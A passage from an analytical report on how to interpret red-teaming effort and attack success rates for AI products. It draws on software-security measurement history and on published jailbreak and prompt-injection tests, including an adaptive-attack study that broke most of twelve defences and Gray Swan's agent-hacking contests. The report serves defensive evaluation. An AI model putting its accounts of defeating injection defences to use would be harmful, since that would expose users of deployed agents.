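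Finally, a tester may find a jailbreak and not report it. Prizes make that less likely, but someone who wants to use the jailbreak, or sell it for more than the prize, has no reason to report it.

### Why many rare flaws favour the attacker

The discussion so far has assumed one kind of break, occurring at a single rate. Real systems have many separate weaknesses, and a vendor can fix each one it finds. These fixes may not help the defender, even though the defender usually has more testers than any attacker. *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), by the security researcher Ross Anderson, uses an invented example to show why.

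He imagined a large product, such as the Windows 2000 operating system, with a million bugs, each of which would turn up on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and has 1,000 hours a year for testing. Brian works for the army and wants to find the bugs before Paddy does. He has the source code, teams of experts and the equivalent of ten million hours of testing a year.

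If a product has a million bugs and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find, testers will find about one bug every 1,000 hours. Paddy finds about one in his first year. Brian finds about 10,000, which is 1% of the total, so there is about a 1% chance that he has found Paddy's bug. Anderson credits Brian with 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance, but at the rates he states, that would require 100 million hours of testing. The corrected figures therefore make his example stronger. After ten years, Paddy has found about ten bugs, and Brian has probably found about one of those ten, despite doing 10,000 times as much testing.

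Fixing bugs hardly slows Paddy down. If the first 10,000 bugs Brian found were all fixed, 990,000 would remain, and Paddy's average wait for a new one would rise from 1,000 hours to 1,010. Paddy needs only one bug that Brian has missed, so Brian would have to find every bug Paddy might use. A vendor in Brian's position could truthfully report a large number of testing hours and fixes while hardly slowing attackers down.

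Anderson considered three possibilities that might help the defence. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, but Paddy would then need only about 100 helpers, still far fewer than the defence needs. Second, one repair might remove a whole family of bugs. Third, the designers might make the security-critical part of the system small enough to check completely, though he doubted that commercial software makers would do so. For AI products the second looks most relevant, because a new classifier can block many jailbreaks that nobody has yet thought of. Anthropic tested classifiers of this kind on a sample of the attacks from the earlier test. The success rate was about 14% against the model with only its ordinary safety training and 0.5% with both classifiers added.

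The example's weakest assumption is that all the bugs are equally rare. In real software, some faults are common and others extremely rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Faults that rare behave much as Anderson describes, but common ones don't, because the defender and the attacker both find them early and the defender can remove them first. The protection testing gives therefore depends on the mix of common and rare faults, and the faults testers find give some information about that mix.

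### Estimating what nobody has found

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out how to estimate the chance of meeting something new while they were breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. Their estimate needs only two numbers:

$$\text{chance that the next test reveals a new kind} \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tests so far, and $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. A kind seen only once could easily have been missed, so if there are many of those, the testers probably missed many others.

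Suppose two hypothetical campaigns each make 1,000 attempts and succeed 40 times. In the first, the successes all exploit the same five weaknesses, each found several times, so the estimated chance that the next attempt will reveal a new weakness is zero or very low. In the second, every success exploits a different weakness, so the estimate is 40 in 1,000, and about one attempt in 25 should reveal another. Although the effort and success rate are the same, fixing everything found would make the first product much safer but leave the second nearly as weak as before.

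Gray Swan's biological-weapons campaign against GPT-5 allows a rough calculation of this kind. Its 277 reports described only six kinds of jailbreak, so at most five can have appeared just once. The estimated rate of new kinds is therefore at most 5 in 28,367 attempts, or about 1 in 5,700. This low rate would be encouraging if the attempts were random draws from a fixed pool, but the people making them could learn from earlier attempts.

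The method has another problem when a campaign finds no breaks. There are then no kinds of break to count, so the estimate is zero whether the campaign made one attempt or a million. In *STADS*, Marcel Böhme (2018) found a way around this for fuzzing, the automated testing of software with huge numbers of generated inputs. He treated a program's behaviours as species. An ecologist who keeps catching insects of new species knows that the survey is incomplete. Similarly, a tester whose inputs keep reaching new parts of a program has reason to think that the unreached parts contain bugs.

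The tester can therefore count new behaviours instead of bugs. Any input that exposes a new bug also shows a new behaviour, so the chance of seeing a new behaviour is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new bug. Böhme checked the estimates on six widely used open-source programs, over a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing, and found that they were reasonably accurate and improved as testing went on.

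In this literature, "residual risk" means the chance that the next test input triggers a bug nobody has found, which is narrower than its meaning in the rest of this report. It covers how likely a new bug is to be found but not how much harm it would cause. It also applies to inputs from the testing tool, and Böhme offers no guarantee about an attacker who generates inputs differently.

Language models have no obvious equivalent of the parts of a program that an input reaches, but near misses, such as partial jailbreaks, might serve as a substitute. In Anthropic's earlier test, testers found many partial jailbreaks and were still getting answers to questions one at a time. If Anthropic had published when each partial jailbreak was found and how many used a method nobody had tried before, outsiders could have judged whether the testers were running out of ideas.

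### When testing adapts

The formula assumes that each test is a random draw from the same pool. When that is true, its estimate of the remaining risk tends to be too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, show that it can greatly overestimate the chance of finding something new, because one unusual input may reach hundreds of connected pieces of code and the formula counts each piece as a separate discovery. Their corrected version counts the input once, and its typical error was a fifth as large. By their calculation, a tester who continued until the standard estimate fell below a chosen limit would waste seven times as much testing as one who used the corrected version.

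Most modern fuzzing tools, however, keep any input that reaches new code and build later inputs from it instead of drawing at random, so they get better at reaching deep parts of the program as they run. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the usual estimates of remaining risk are then too low, because they assume that the chance of finding a particular error stays fixed when it actually rises over time. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks low enough may need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to actually reach that level of risk.

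Böhme and colleagues proposed estimates that allow for this, but in 2026 Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues wrote that the same bias still prevents accurate estimates of how much of a program a modern tool can reach. Researchers who study these tools can at least measure how many inputs a tool has generated and how much code those inputs have reached. Human red-teamers adapt at least as much as the tools do, and vendors rarely publish even the number of attempts. A total of hours is therefore unlikely to give a precise estimate of undiscovered jailbreaks, since specialists struggle to make similar estimates with much more detailed data.

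Adaptive testing still becomes less productive eventually. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, tested almost 300 open-source programs with two popular tools, using more than four years of computing time. Doubling the number of machines let them find the same bugs in half the time. But to find more bugs in the same time, they had to multiply the number of machines again for each additional bug. If finding one extra bug takes twice as many machines, for example, finding five takes 32 times as many.

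In the paper's example, a company runs a bug-finding tool on 25,000 machines and has stopped finding bugs. It then runs the same tool on 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. By the paper's rule, an attacker with the same tool would need 250 million machines to find about five more in a month.

This is much better news for defenders than Anderson's example because the mixture of flaws is different. Anderson assumes so many equally rare bugs that finding 10,000 of them makes the next no harder to find. In Böhme and Falk's programs, testers find the easy bugs first, and the remaining ones are progressively harder to find. Their result also assumes that the attacker uses the same tool as the defender. An attacker with a new method may easily find flaws that were nearly impossible to find with the old one. OpenAI, for example, reported that its automated attacker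 found strategies against Atlas that its human testers had missed.

### What a record of finds over time would add

Outsiders can tell which of these situations a product is in from when the breaks were found, but not from the total number of hours. Suppose two campaigns of 3,000 hours each found six serious breaks, and the vendors fixed each one at once. In the first campaign, the breaks came after 50, 120, 200, 350, 600 and 900 hours, and the last 2,100 hours produced none. In the second, they came roughly every 500 hours until the end. The vendors could publish identical summaries, but the first product, if its fixes were sound, has a 68% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours by Littlewood and Strigini's formula. In the second product, testers would be expected to find about two more breaks in that time.

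Littlewood and Strigini give a real record of this kind, from the testing of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the expected time to the next failure was 289 units of running time. After 130, it was 1,054. The system had become nearly four times as reliable, but this had taken almost twelve times as much testing. Someone with this record can see that the testing was working and estimate how much more testing the next improvement would take, which they couldn't do from the total running time alone.

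For an AI product, a useful record would give the number of hours or attempts it took to find each weakness, the kind of weakness, and the version in which testers found it. It would also include near misses, the date of each fix, and the number of testers who found each weakness independently. A weakness that ten people found was probably easy to find. A long list of weaknesses that only one person found suggests that many more remain. The vendor could provide all of this without explaining how any attack works.

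Anthropic's demonstration averaged one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. But according to the few dates Anthropic published, all four people who passed all eight questions did so in the last two days, when the testers knew the system best. If Anthropic had closed the demonstration after five days, it could have reported that hundreds of people had attacked the system, probably for more than 2,000 hours, and that nobody had passed all eight questions.

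## What software security learned about measuring effort

Computer security faced the problem of interpreting red-teaming hours long before AI products existed. In the early 1970s, the US armed forces wanted to run secret and unclassified work on the same shared computers, so they used "tiger teams" of friendly attackers to test whether one user could reach another's files. In these early penetration tests, the attackers usually succeeded. In 1974 Paul Karger and Roger Schell published an attack on Multics, an operating system designed with unusual care for security, and reported weaknesses in its hardware, software and operating procedures.

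Vendors tended to respond by repairing whatever the team had found and then inviting another attack. Critics, including Schell, called this "penetrate and patch". The next team usually found something else, and a repair could create a new hole. When a team finally found nothing, nobody knew whether it had missed holes that were still there. A vendor could go through many rounds of this and still have no basis for saying what holes remained.

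Gary McGraw, a software security specialist, made a similar point about automated security tests in his book *Software Security* (2006). He called them "badness-ometers", with a dial that runs from "deep trouble" to "who knows". A product that fails a standard set of tests has serious problems, but one that passes may still have them. McGraw was writing about ready-made tests, which don't adapt to the product being tested. His description is a little too pessimistic for long campaigns by skilled people, which can at least rule out easy breaks and so provide much stronger evidence.

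The US Department of Defense tried to replace "penetrate and patch" with the Orange Book, a set of criteria from the 1980s that graded computer systems mainly on their design, security features and development process. This gave buyers a grade that didn't depend on the results of one team's month of attacks, but the grade still didn't measure how hard the system was to break.

### Replacing time with effort

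Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, argued that a buyer could not even be sure that a system with a higher Orange Book grade was more secure in use than one with a lower grade. They wanted something like the measures that reliability engineers already had, such as the average time between failures. (Bev Littlewood is also the co-author of the reliability work in the previous section.)

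Time itself would not do. A server that nobody attacks can run for ten years without a breach, and those ten years are no evidence that it could resist an attack. Littlewood and colleagues therefore replaced time with the effort an attacker spends. If $E$ is the effort needed for the next breach, the security of a system is the function

$$R(e) = P(E > e)$$

which is the probability that the system survives an attack costing $e$. From this, one could work out the average effort per breach, or the chance of resisting an attacker with a given budget.

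The definition separates how well a product resists a given amount of effort from how much effort attackers will spend on it. A vendor's tests can only address the product's resistance. Attackers' effort depends on the customer, since a bank's email agent will attract more determined attackers than a bakery's.

But what is effort? Littlewood and colleagues included money, elapsed time, experience and ability. An attacker may spend most of it away from the target, by practising on a different system for example, and a bribe uses it up all at once. They had no formula for turning these ingredients into one number. Even with such a number, they didn't know how to add it up across people. In the simplest model, attackers are alike and independent, and the chance that a system survives all of them is

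$$R(e_1, \dots, e_n) = e^{-\lambda(e_1 + \dots + e_n)}$$

where $e_i$ is the effort of attacker $i$ and $\lambda$ is the rate of breaches per unit of effort. Only the total matters here, so 400 people working 12.5 hours each are equivalent to 10 people working 500 hours each. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that this was reasonable, and wondered whether some systems give way only to an attack above a certain size. Suppose a product's one serious weakness takes about 50 hours of continuous study to find. The ten people would have a good chance of finding it, and the 400 would almost certainly miss it. On average, OpenAI's GPT-5 campaign was close to the 400-person case.

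They were also unsure whether breaches would arrive at a steady rate. Attackers presumably try their most promising ideas early, which should make breaches rarer over time, but they also learn about the system, which should make breaches more frequent. These effects might roughly cancel out, or one might dominate.

A failed attack can also teach the attacker something useful. Littlewood and colleagues gave the example of someone who guesses passwords at random from a finite list without repeating any. If the list has 10,000 entries, the chance that the next guess works is 1 in 10,000 at the start and 1 in 1,000 after 9,000 failures. The owner sees only failed attacks, while the attacker gets steadily closer and could sell what she has learned. People who spend weeks failing to break an AI product may gain similar knowledge, and a count of breaks won't include that knowledge.

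Littlewood and colleagues recommended starting with only modestly secure systems, because researchers would see too few breaches of very secure ones to learn anything. AI risks today also differ in how often breaches occur. Prompt injection against some agents succeeds often enough to give a usable rate, but universal jailbreaks of the strongest biological safeguards are rare, so an estimate of the effort they take may rest on a few cases.

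### Students as attackers

Early in 1993, two of the same researchers joined a group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden to see whether anyone could collect data on effort. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment in which final-year computer engineering students attacked a working university system of 22 workstations and a shared file server. The students were ordinary users of the system with a strong interest in computers, not professional attackers. They had to report what they tried, how long it took and what they gained.

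Twenty-two people came to the first briefing, and 13 submitted at least one report. Over seven weeks they sent in 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of them in the first few days. Several broke into the system so easily that they lost interest and stopped. The breaches were real, but the researchers considered the totals nearly meaningless because the students counted attacks and breaches differently, and one reported as two breaches what another reported as one.

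The recorded hours were also unreliable. Some students counted the time they spent planning, while others counted only the time they spent interacting with the system. They often worked on several attacks at once and couldn't say how long each had taken. There was clear evidence that some underestimated their working time. One student took much longer over an attack that most of the others already knew, because he or she had to look it up in the manuals. It is unclear whether the extra time should count as more effort or as the same effort by someone with less skill.

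Automation also made effort harder to measure. The system's logs recorded more than 73,000 commands and programs run by the attackers, most of them started by software. Some students ran a program on many machines at once and came back later to read the results. The researchers could count the minutes a student spent, the hours the program ran or the computing time it used, but they had no rule for combining them. Dreadnode's demonstration with an AI attacker has the same ambiguity on a larger scale.

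The Chalmers group went on to run fuller experiments, and Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) used the data in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* to propose that an attack has three phases. In the learning phase, attackers get to know the system and seldom succeed. In the standard attack phase, they use known methods and are much more likely to succeed. When those methods run out, they enter an innovative phase, where they have to invent new ones and seldom succeed. *Security intrusion process* (1997), a companion article about an experiment in which undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system, attributes any breach in the learning phase to luck.

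During the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, which means breaches came at the steady average rate that the formulas in the previous section assume. An hour of attacking was therefore about equally likely to produce a breach at any point in that phase, and Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that the ordinary mathematics of reliability might apply.

This is the best experimental support for treating hours as a unit, but it covers only one phase of attacks by students on ordinary 1990s computers. If each tester stays only briefly, as in the GPT-5 campaign, the total hours may consist mostly of the learning phase. As a product's defences improve, fewer known methods work on it, so successful attackers increasingly have to invent new ones. The experiment gives no reason to expect those inventive attacks to succeed at a constant rate. The late successes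 in Anthropic's public demonstration look more like the result of learning than like random events occurring at a constant rate.

### Scoring the effort that an attack requires

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls, replaced the Orange Book and its European and Canadian counterparts around the end of the 1990s. Under its evaluation manual, evaluators measure the effort a particular attack takes by giving points for five factors and adding them up. The total, called the attack potential, indicates roughly how capable an attacker has to be to carry out that attack.

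In version 3.1 of the manual, the score for elapsed time ranges from 0 points (up to a day) to 19 (more than six months). The score for expertise ranges from 0 (a layman) to 8 (a team with several kinds of expert), and the score for knowledge of the product from 0 (public information) to 11 (secrets known to very few people). Access to the product, which the manual calls the window of opportunity, scores at most 10 points, and equipment at most 9.

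Suppose an expert spends three weeks finding a way to make a company's email agent leak files. She uses an ordinary laptop, an account that is easy to get and design documents that the vendor shares only with business partners. Later someone publishes a tool that lets anyone repeat the attack in an hour.

| Factor | Expert's attack | Points | With the published tool | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
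| Elapsed time | Three weeks | 4 | One hour | 0 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | Layman | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted | 3 | Public | 0 |
| Access | Easy | 1 | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 | Standard | 0 |
| **Total** | | **14** | | **1** |

A total of 14 falls in the manual's "moderate" band, which runs from 14 to 19. If this is the easiest attack on the agent, the product resists attackers in the two bands below, "basic" and "enhanced-basic". Once the tool is public, the total drops to 1 and the product has no rating, even though its code is the same. For this reason, smart card evaluators use a version of the scheme that scores finding an attack separately from repeating it.

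The scale assigns points to differences that an hour count doesn't show. The attack would have scored 3 more points if the expert had needed six weeks instead of three, and 3 fewer if a merely proficient person could have done it. The extra three weeks therefore count for as much as the difference between a proficient attacker and an expert. These values are conventions, and they may be wrong for AI products, where a model can write and run thousands of attempts for someone with little skill. But they are explicit, so an outsider who disagrees can change the points and add them up again.

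Attack potential also differs from red-teaming hours because it measures the effort that a particular attack needs, which makes it an outcome figure. Six months of unsuccessful work on the email agent would not earn the product 19 points. The evaluators would have to argue that no attack below the chosen band works, using their own search for weaknesses as well as the score.

### What a certificate covers

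Buyers of certified products more often see another number, the evaluation assurance level (EAL), which runs from 1 to 7. It mostly grades how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product and its development. At EAL1 they do little more than test its functions, while at EAL7 the developer must supply a formally verified design. The levels also set minimum standards of resistance. In version 3.1, EAL4 products must withstand attackers in the "enhanced-basic" band, and EAL6 products must withstand those in the "high" band. But much of the difference between levels is in the documents, design evidence and testing required. An EAL is therefore closer to an effort figure, although it reflects the effort of evaluating a product rather than attacking it.

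Critics can point to many certified products with serious flaws. Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002, and Microsoft kept issuing patches for critical weaknesses in it. In 2017, researchers showed that a software library on certified Infineon chips had been generating weak cryptographic keys for years, and Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards.

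Defenders of certification reply that a certificate covers one version, in one configuration, against the threats its documents name. The Windows 2000 evaluation followed a government profile for systems whose users are not hostile and that need protection only from inadvertent or casual attempts to break in. The computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro criticized the evaluation for this at the time. A customer who connected Windows 2000 to the internet was using it outside the certificate's conditions.

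The reply is correct, and it shows that someone who reads only the level learns little. The meaning of red-teaming hours also depends on the conditions of the test. The Common Criteria at least require a written description of the threats and the configuration, and most announcements of red-teaming hours omit both.

### Seven and a half years of looking for flaws

Both the experiments and the scoring scheme deal with single attacks. A buyer also wants to know whether years of finding and fixing flaws make a product safer, and for a long time nobody had good evidence that they did. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla could not rule out that people find flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate. If so, patching would have done little to reduce the number of flaws left for attackers.

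Two years later, Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, tested the idea on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritized security and audited their code heavily. They chose it partly because, if the idea failed there, it would be unlikely to hold for other software. They collected the flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and searched old versions of the code by hand to find when each flaw had entered it. Rescorla's database had often lacked reliable dates of this kind.

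They counted 140 flaws, 87 of which (62%) had been there at the start. Code unchanged since the start made up 61% of the final version, so the old code's share of the flaws was about in proportion to its size. Half the reported flaws in the old code had survived for at least 2.6 years, and the true figure is probably longer because some flaws were still undiscovered when the study ended.

Reports of the old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Only one of the seven reliability models Ozment and Schechter tried fitted the data acceptably. According to that model, the expected rate fell from about one old flaw every 20 days to one every 42 days, and people had found 67.6% of the total. That would leave roughly 40 old flaws undiscovered after seven and a half years of public scrutiny.

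OpenBSD's security did improve with age, but slowly. The decline in vulnerability reports didn't become statistically significant until the sixth year of data. Most AI products will never have a record that long. OpenAI withdrew Atlas within ten months of its release, and developers replace or retrain models far faster than OpenBSD's developers replaced their code. A vendor may find many flaws in each version without getting the benefit that OpenBSD got from keeping most of its old code.

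Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that the reports didn't record how many people had been looking for flaws, how long they had spent or how skilled they were. If half as many people were searching in the later years, reports would have fallen by about half even if the flaws had been just as easy to find. If more people were searching, OpenBSD improved by more than the fall in reports indicates. The counts probably also understate the improvement because they leave out several changes OpenBSD's developers had made that reduced the harm flaws could do without removing them.

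Later work supports both the finding and the worry. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox web browser. Both became less vulnerable with time, but the improvement seems to have come more from cleaning up old code than from writing more secure new code. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of fixes in Mozilla's software and in the web server Tomcat rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. More people may have produced more fixes, or more flaws may have drawn in more people. In either case, changes in the number of fixes over time can partly reflect changes in staffing.

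OpenBSD's records showed when vulnerabilities were found but not how much effort went into finding them. Red-teaming announcements that give only hours have the opposite gap, because they leave out what was found and when.

### Can anyone check a security measure?

By the late 2000s researchers had proposed many ways to quantify security. Verendel (2009), in *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*, surveyed them and concluded that hardly anyone had checked the methods against data from real systems, or against one another. Many of the methods also relied on assumptions from other fields, such as reliability engineering, without good evidence that they held for security. By "weak" he meant that the idea lacked support, not that it was false.

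Adam Shostack, a security specialist, thought Verendel had used the wrong standard. In Shostack + Friends' *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?* (2010), he objected to the hypothesis that numbers can "correctly" represent security as a whole. Nobody can put a person's health into one correct number either, but doctors measure many parts of it usefully. This is a good argument against giving up on measurement. It fits the history above, where the exponential pattern at Chalmers and the falling rate in OpenBSD each describe one aspect of security under stated conditions.

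Blood pressure is useful because doctors have followed large numbers of people and found that those with high readings have more strokes. Nobody has published a comparable study showing that AI products with more red-teaming hours suffer fewer breaks after release, and such a study would be hard to do with today's disclosures. Verendel's criticism therefore applies fully to hours, but less to the estimates used in fuzzing, which researchers have tested against actual results.

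Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that nobody can refute a claim that some precaution is necessary for security. Refuting it would require showing that some system is secure without the precaution. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because a successful attack may still come. The list of precautions considered necessary can therefore grow as new attacks appear, while no evidence can justify removing any of them.

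The claim that a vendor needs at least 5,000 hours of red teaming before a safe release is hard to disprove. If a product with 50 hours goes unbroken for two years, a supporter can answer that it was lucky or that somebody broke it in secret. If a product with 5,000 hours is broken in a week, the supporter can answer that 5,000 hours were necessary but not enough, and ask for 10,000. The required hours could keep rising without anyone learning whether the last few thousand helped.

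Herley's argument is sound for unqualified claims about security, but it is much weaker against a claim that specifies the attacker, the effort and the version. For example, a trial can prove wrong the claim that "fewer than one in ten testers chosen in this way will break this version within 40 hours." The claim doesn't cover other attackers, but a second team can repeat the trial, and a buyer can compare two products that have been through it. Littlewood and colleagues had this kind of claim in mind when they defined security as the chance of surviving a given effort.

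Anthropic's two tests of its classifiers came close to this. If Anthropic had used the earlier result to forecast how long the demonstration system would withstand attack, the demonstration would have tested the forecast as well as the product. OpenAI gave no forecast with its "thousands of hours" on prompt injection, so no later attack on its products can be evidence against the figure.

### When an effort figure was informative

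Effort did become informative in some of this work, where researchers or evaluators tied it to particular breaks, as the attack-potential score does, or to a series of breaks long enough to show a pattern, as Jonsson and Olovsson did. They also kept the target unchanged or tracked what had changed in it. The Chalmers pilot showed that participants also have to agree before they start on what counts as an hour and what counts as a breach, because the researchers could not reconstruct either from the logs afterwards.

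Most products will never get an experiment like that, so outsiders need evidence that is easier to get. In *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, Christey (2006) suggested looking at how extensively people had audited a product, who those people were, and how complex the flaws they found were. He was responding to a joke about Sendmail, a mail program notorious for its security holes. He argued that a long history of bugs should not be treated as a sign of how secure a product is today compared with others. The recent holes in Sendmail were complex and far from obvious, which suggested that people had already found the simple ones.

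Christey's test combines effort with outcome and needs no formula. Under this test, an AI product whose latest known jailbreak took a skilled team several weeks would rate better than one that a newcomer broke in an afternoon, even if the second had been through ten times as many hours of red teaming. The test works only when somebody has recently found a flaw and described how hard it was to find. Outsiders can't apply it to a product with no published breaks, however many hours of red teaming the vendor reports.

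## Attack success rates against attackers who adapt

When nobody has published a break of a product, an outsider may still have an attack success rate from the vendor's tests. Testers calculate these rates in three ways:

- The rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that work.
- The rate per scenario is the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt works. A scenario is one task for the agent combined with one harmful goal for the attacker.
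- The rate after $k$ attempts is the chance that an attacker who can try $k$ times at a scenario succeeds at least once.

A rate per scenario means little unless the testers state how many tries the attacker had, since almost any scenario may give way eventually.

If every attempt works with probability $p$, and a failure doesn't change the chances of the next attempt, the rate after $k$ attempts is

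$$P(k) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries if the attempts are independent and the success rate is the same for every attempt. Real test results often don't fit these assumptions.

### When successes cluster

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 gives enough detail to check the formula. Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, attempted prompt injections against Mythos 5 in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Without extra safeguards, 36 of the 8,000 attempts (0.45%) worked. At that rate, 200 independent attempts would have a 59% chance of breaking a given scenario, so we would expect Shade to break about 24 of the 40, but it broke 8.

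The 36 successes were therefore concentrated in a few scenarios. Suppose that 32 of the scenarios were unbreakable and that attempts at the other 8 worked 2.25% of the time. The average success rate would still be 0.45%, but applying the formula to each group separately would predict 7.9 broken scenarios. The real scenarios probably don't divide so neatly. But whenever scenarios differ in difficulty, putting their average success rate into the formula overstates how many will break.

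The same thing happened in several other tests of Anthropic's models, including some from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1. In each test, the attacker had up to 200 attempts per scenario and the model had no extra protection against prompt injection.

| Test | Success per attempt | Scenarios broken, by the formula | Scenarios actually broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, coding | 0.45% | 59% | 20% (8 of 40) |
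| Mythos 5, graphical interface | 0.82% | 81% | 29% (4 of 14) |
| Opus 5, coding | 2.68% | 99.6% | 68% (27 of 40) |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | Practically all | 78.6% |
| Fable 5.1, graphical interface | 0.07% | 13% | 14% (2 of 14) |

The formula works only in the last row, where just two attacks succeeded, each in a different scenario. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, and 78.6% is the rate you would get if attacks succeeded in 11 of 14 scenarios. If there were 14 scenarios, as in Anthropic's later tests of this kind, a single scenario changes the result by about seven percentage points.

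The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added safeguards to Mythos 5 in the coding test, the rate per attempt fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The extra breaks came from scenarios where 1 attempt in 200 worked instead of none. Anthropic calculated that chance could easily explain the difference, so a buyer shouldn't conclude that the safeguards did harm, though they helped little in this test.

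Which rate a buyer needs depends on the attacker. If a criminal sends one poisoned email to each of 1,000 companies, the rate per attempt matters. At 0.45%, he could expect four or five successes if the companies' agents resembled the average test scenario. Someone determined to get into one particular company will keep trying, so the rate after many attempts matters more. If that company's setup resembles one of the eight weak scenarios, at least one of 200 attempts would very probably succeed. The company can't check whether it does, because Anthropic doesn't identify the eight.

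### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

Testers can replay a fixed set of attacks that somebody wrote earlier, perhaps against other models. This takes little work, and products are easier to compare because everyone can run the same set. Testers can also use adaptive attacks, which they adjust to the system being tested. These take more work and are harder to repeat, but they are closer to what a serious attacker would do.

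In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much this choice matters by testing 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, using fixed attacks or automated ones that took little account of the defence. For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of adaptive attack they thought most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power.

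| Defence | Type | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Extra instructions to the model | Above 95% |
| RPO | Extra instructions to the model | 96% and 98%, by two methods |
| Circuit Breakers | Training against known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training against known attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training against known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detector | Above 90% |
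| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Every case tested |
| MELON | Hidden check | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and MetaSecAlign gave almost no protection against the adaptive attacks. Fixed attacks had worked about 1% of the time against the first two and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, so an outsider who read only those results would have thought all three defenses blocked nearly all attacks.

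The researchers also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences. Participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human participants in 100%.

A scenario counted toward that 100% if anyone in the contest broke it, so the figure doesn't show that a typical participant did better than the automated search. The search's failures were still poor evidence of safety. If the researchers had stopped after the search, nearly a third of those scenarios would have looked secure even though people could break them.

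A buyer can draw only limited conclusions from this study. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence alone, while a commercial product usually combines several. They do report, however, that combining detectors didn't stop their attacks either. They kept each defence's original benchmark where they could, so PIGuard's 71% attack success rate doesn't prove it is better than a defence with 95%. Against the detectors, the automated attacker could also see the detector's confidence score after each try, which a real attacker often can't.

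Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, and they deliberately did not study how hard it was. In their view, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors should not count as having the kind of security that cryptography provides. That standard is sensible for research, but a bakery whose email agent can only read orders might be happy with such a defence, because nobody would spend that much to read them. The researchers also think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

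### Two public competitions

Gray Swan's competitions apply adaptive attacks to commercial models on a much larger scale. *Security challenges in AI agent deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes an early one, held with UK AISI. In this contest, mentioned earlier, participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. They tried to make agents in 44 realistic scenarios break rules such as those against revealing private data or moving money without permission. More than 60,000 attacks succeeded.

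Only about 3.3% of attempts succeeded, but attackers broke every model. For most kinds of violation, they succeeded against nearly all the agents within 10 to 100 tries. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, and larger or more capable models were not reliably harder to break.

*How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a later contest limited to indirect injections. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, which covered coding, using other software tools and controlling a graphical interface. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer to the user. By this stricter standard, 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Attacks again succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini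 2.5 Pro.

The two averages are almost identical, but agents may still have made progress between the contests. The contests differed in their models, scenarios, types of attack and definitions of success, and the participants may have improved as well.

After each contest, Gray Swan turned successful attacks into a benchmark that it can run on newer models. For the earlier benchmark, it chose attacks that had worked on several models, not just the one a participant had targeted. Participants adapted their attacks to the models in the contest, but the benchmark reuses those attacks unchanged. A newer model may do well because it is more secure, because its developer trained it on similar attacks, or because nobody designed the attacks for it.

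In Gray Swan's results, models that took part in a competition typically do worse on the resulting benchmark, because many of the attacks were tailored to them. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that weren't targets in the competitions. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that every published score comes from attacks that nobody had adapted to the model being tested.

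### The newest benchmark figures

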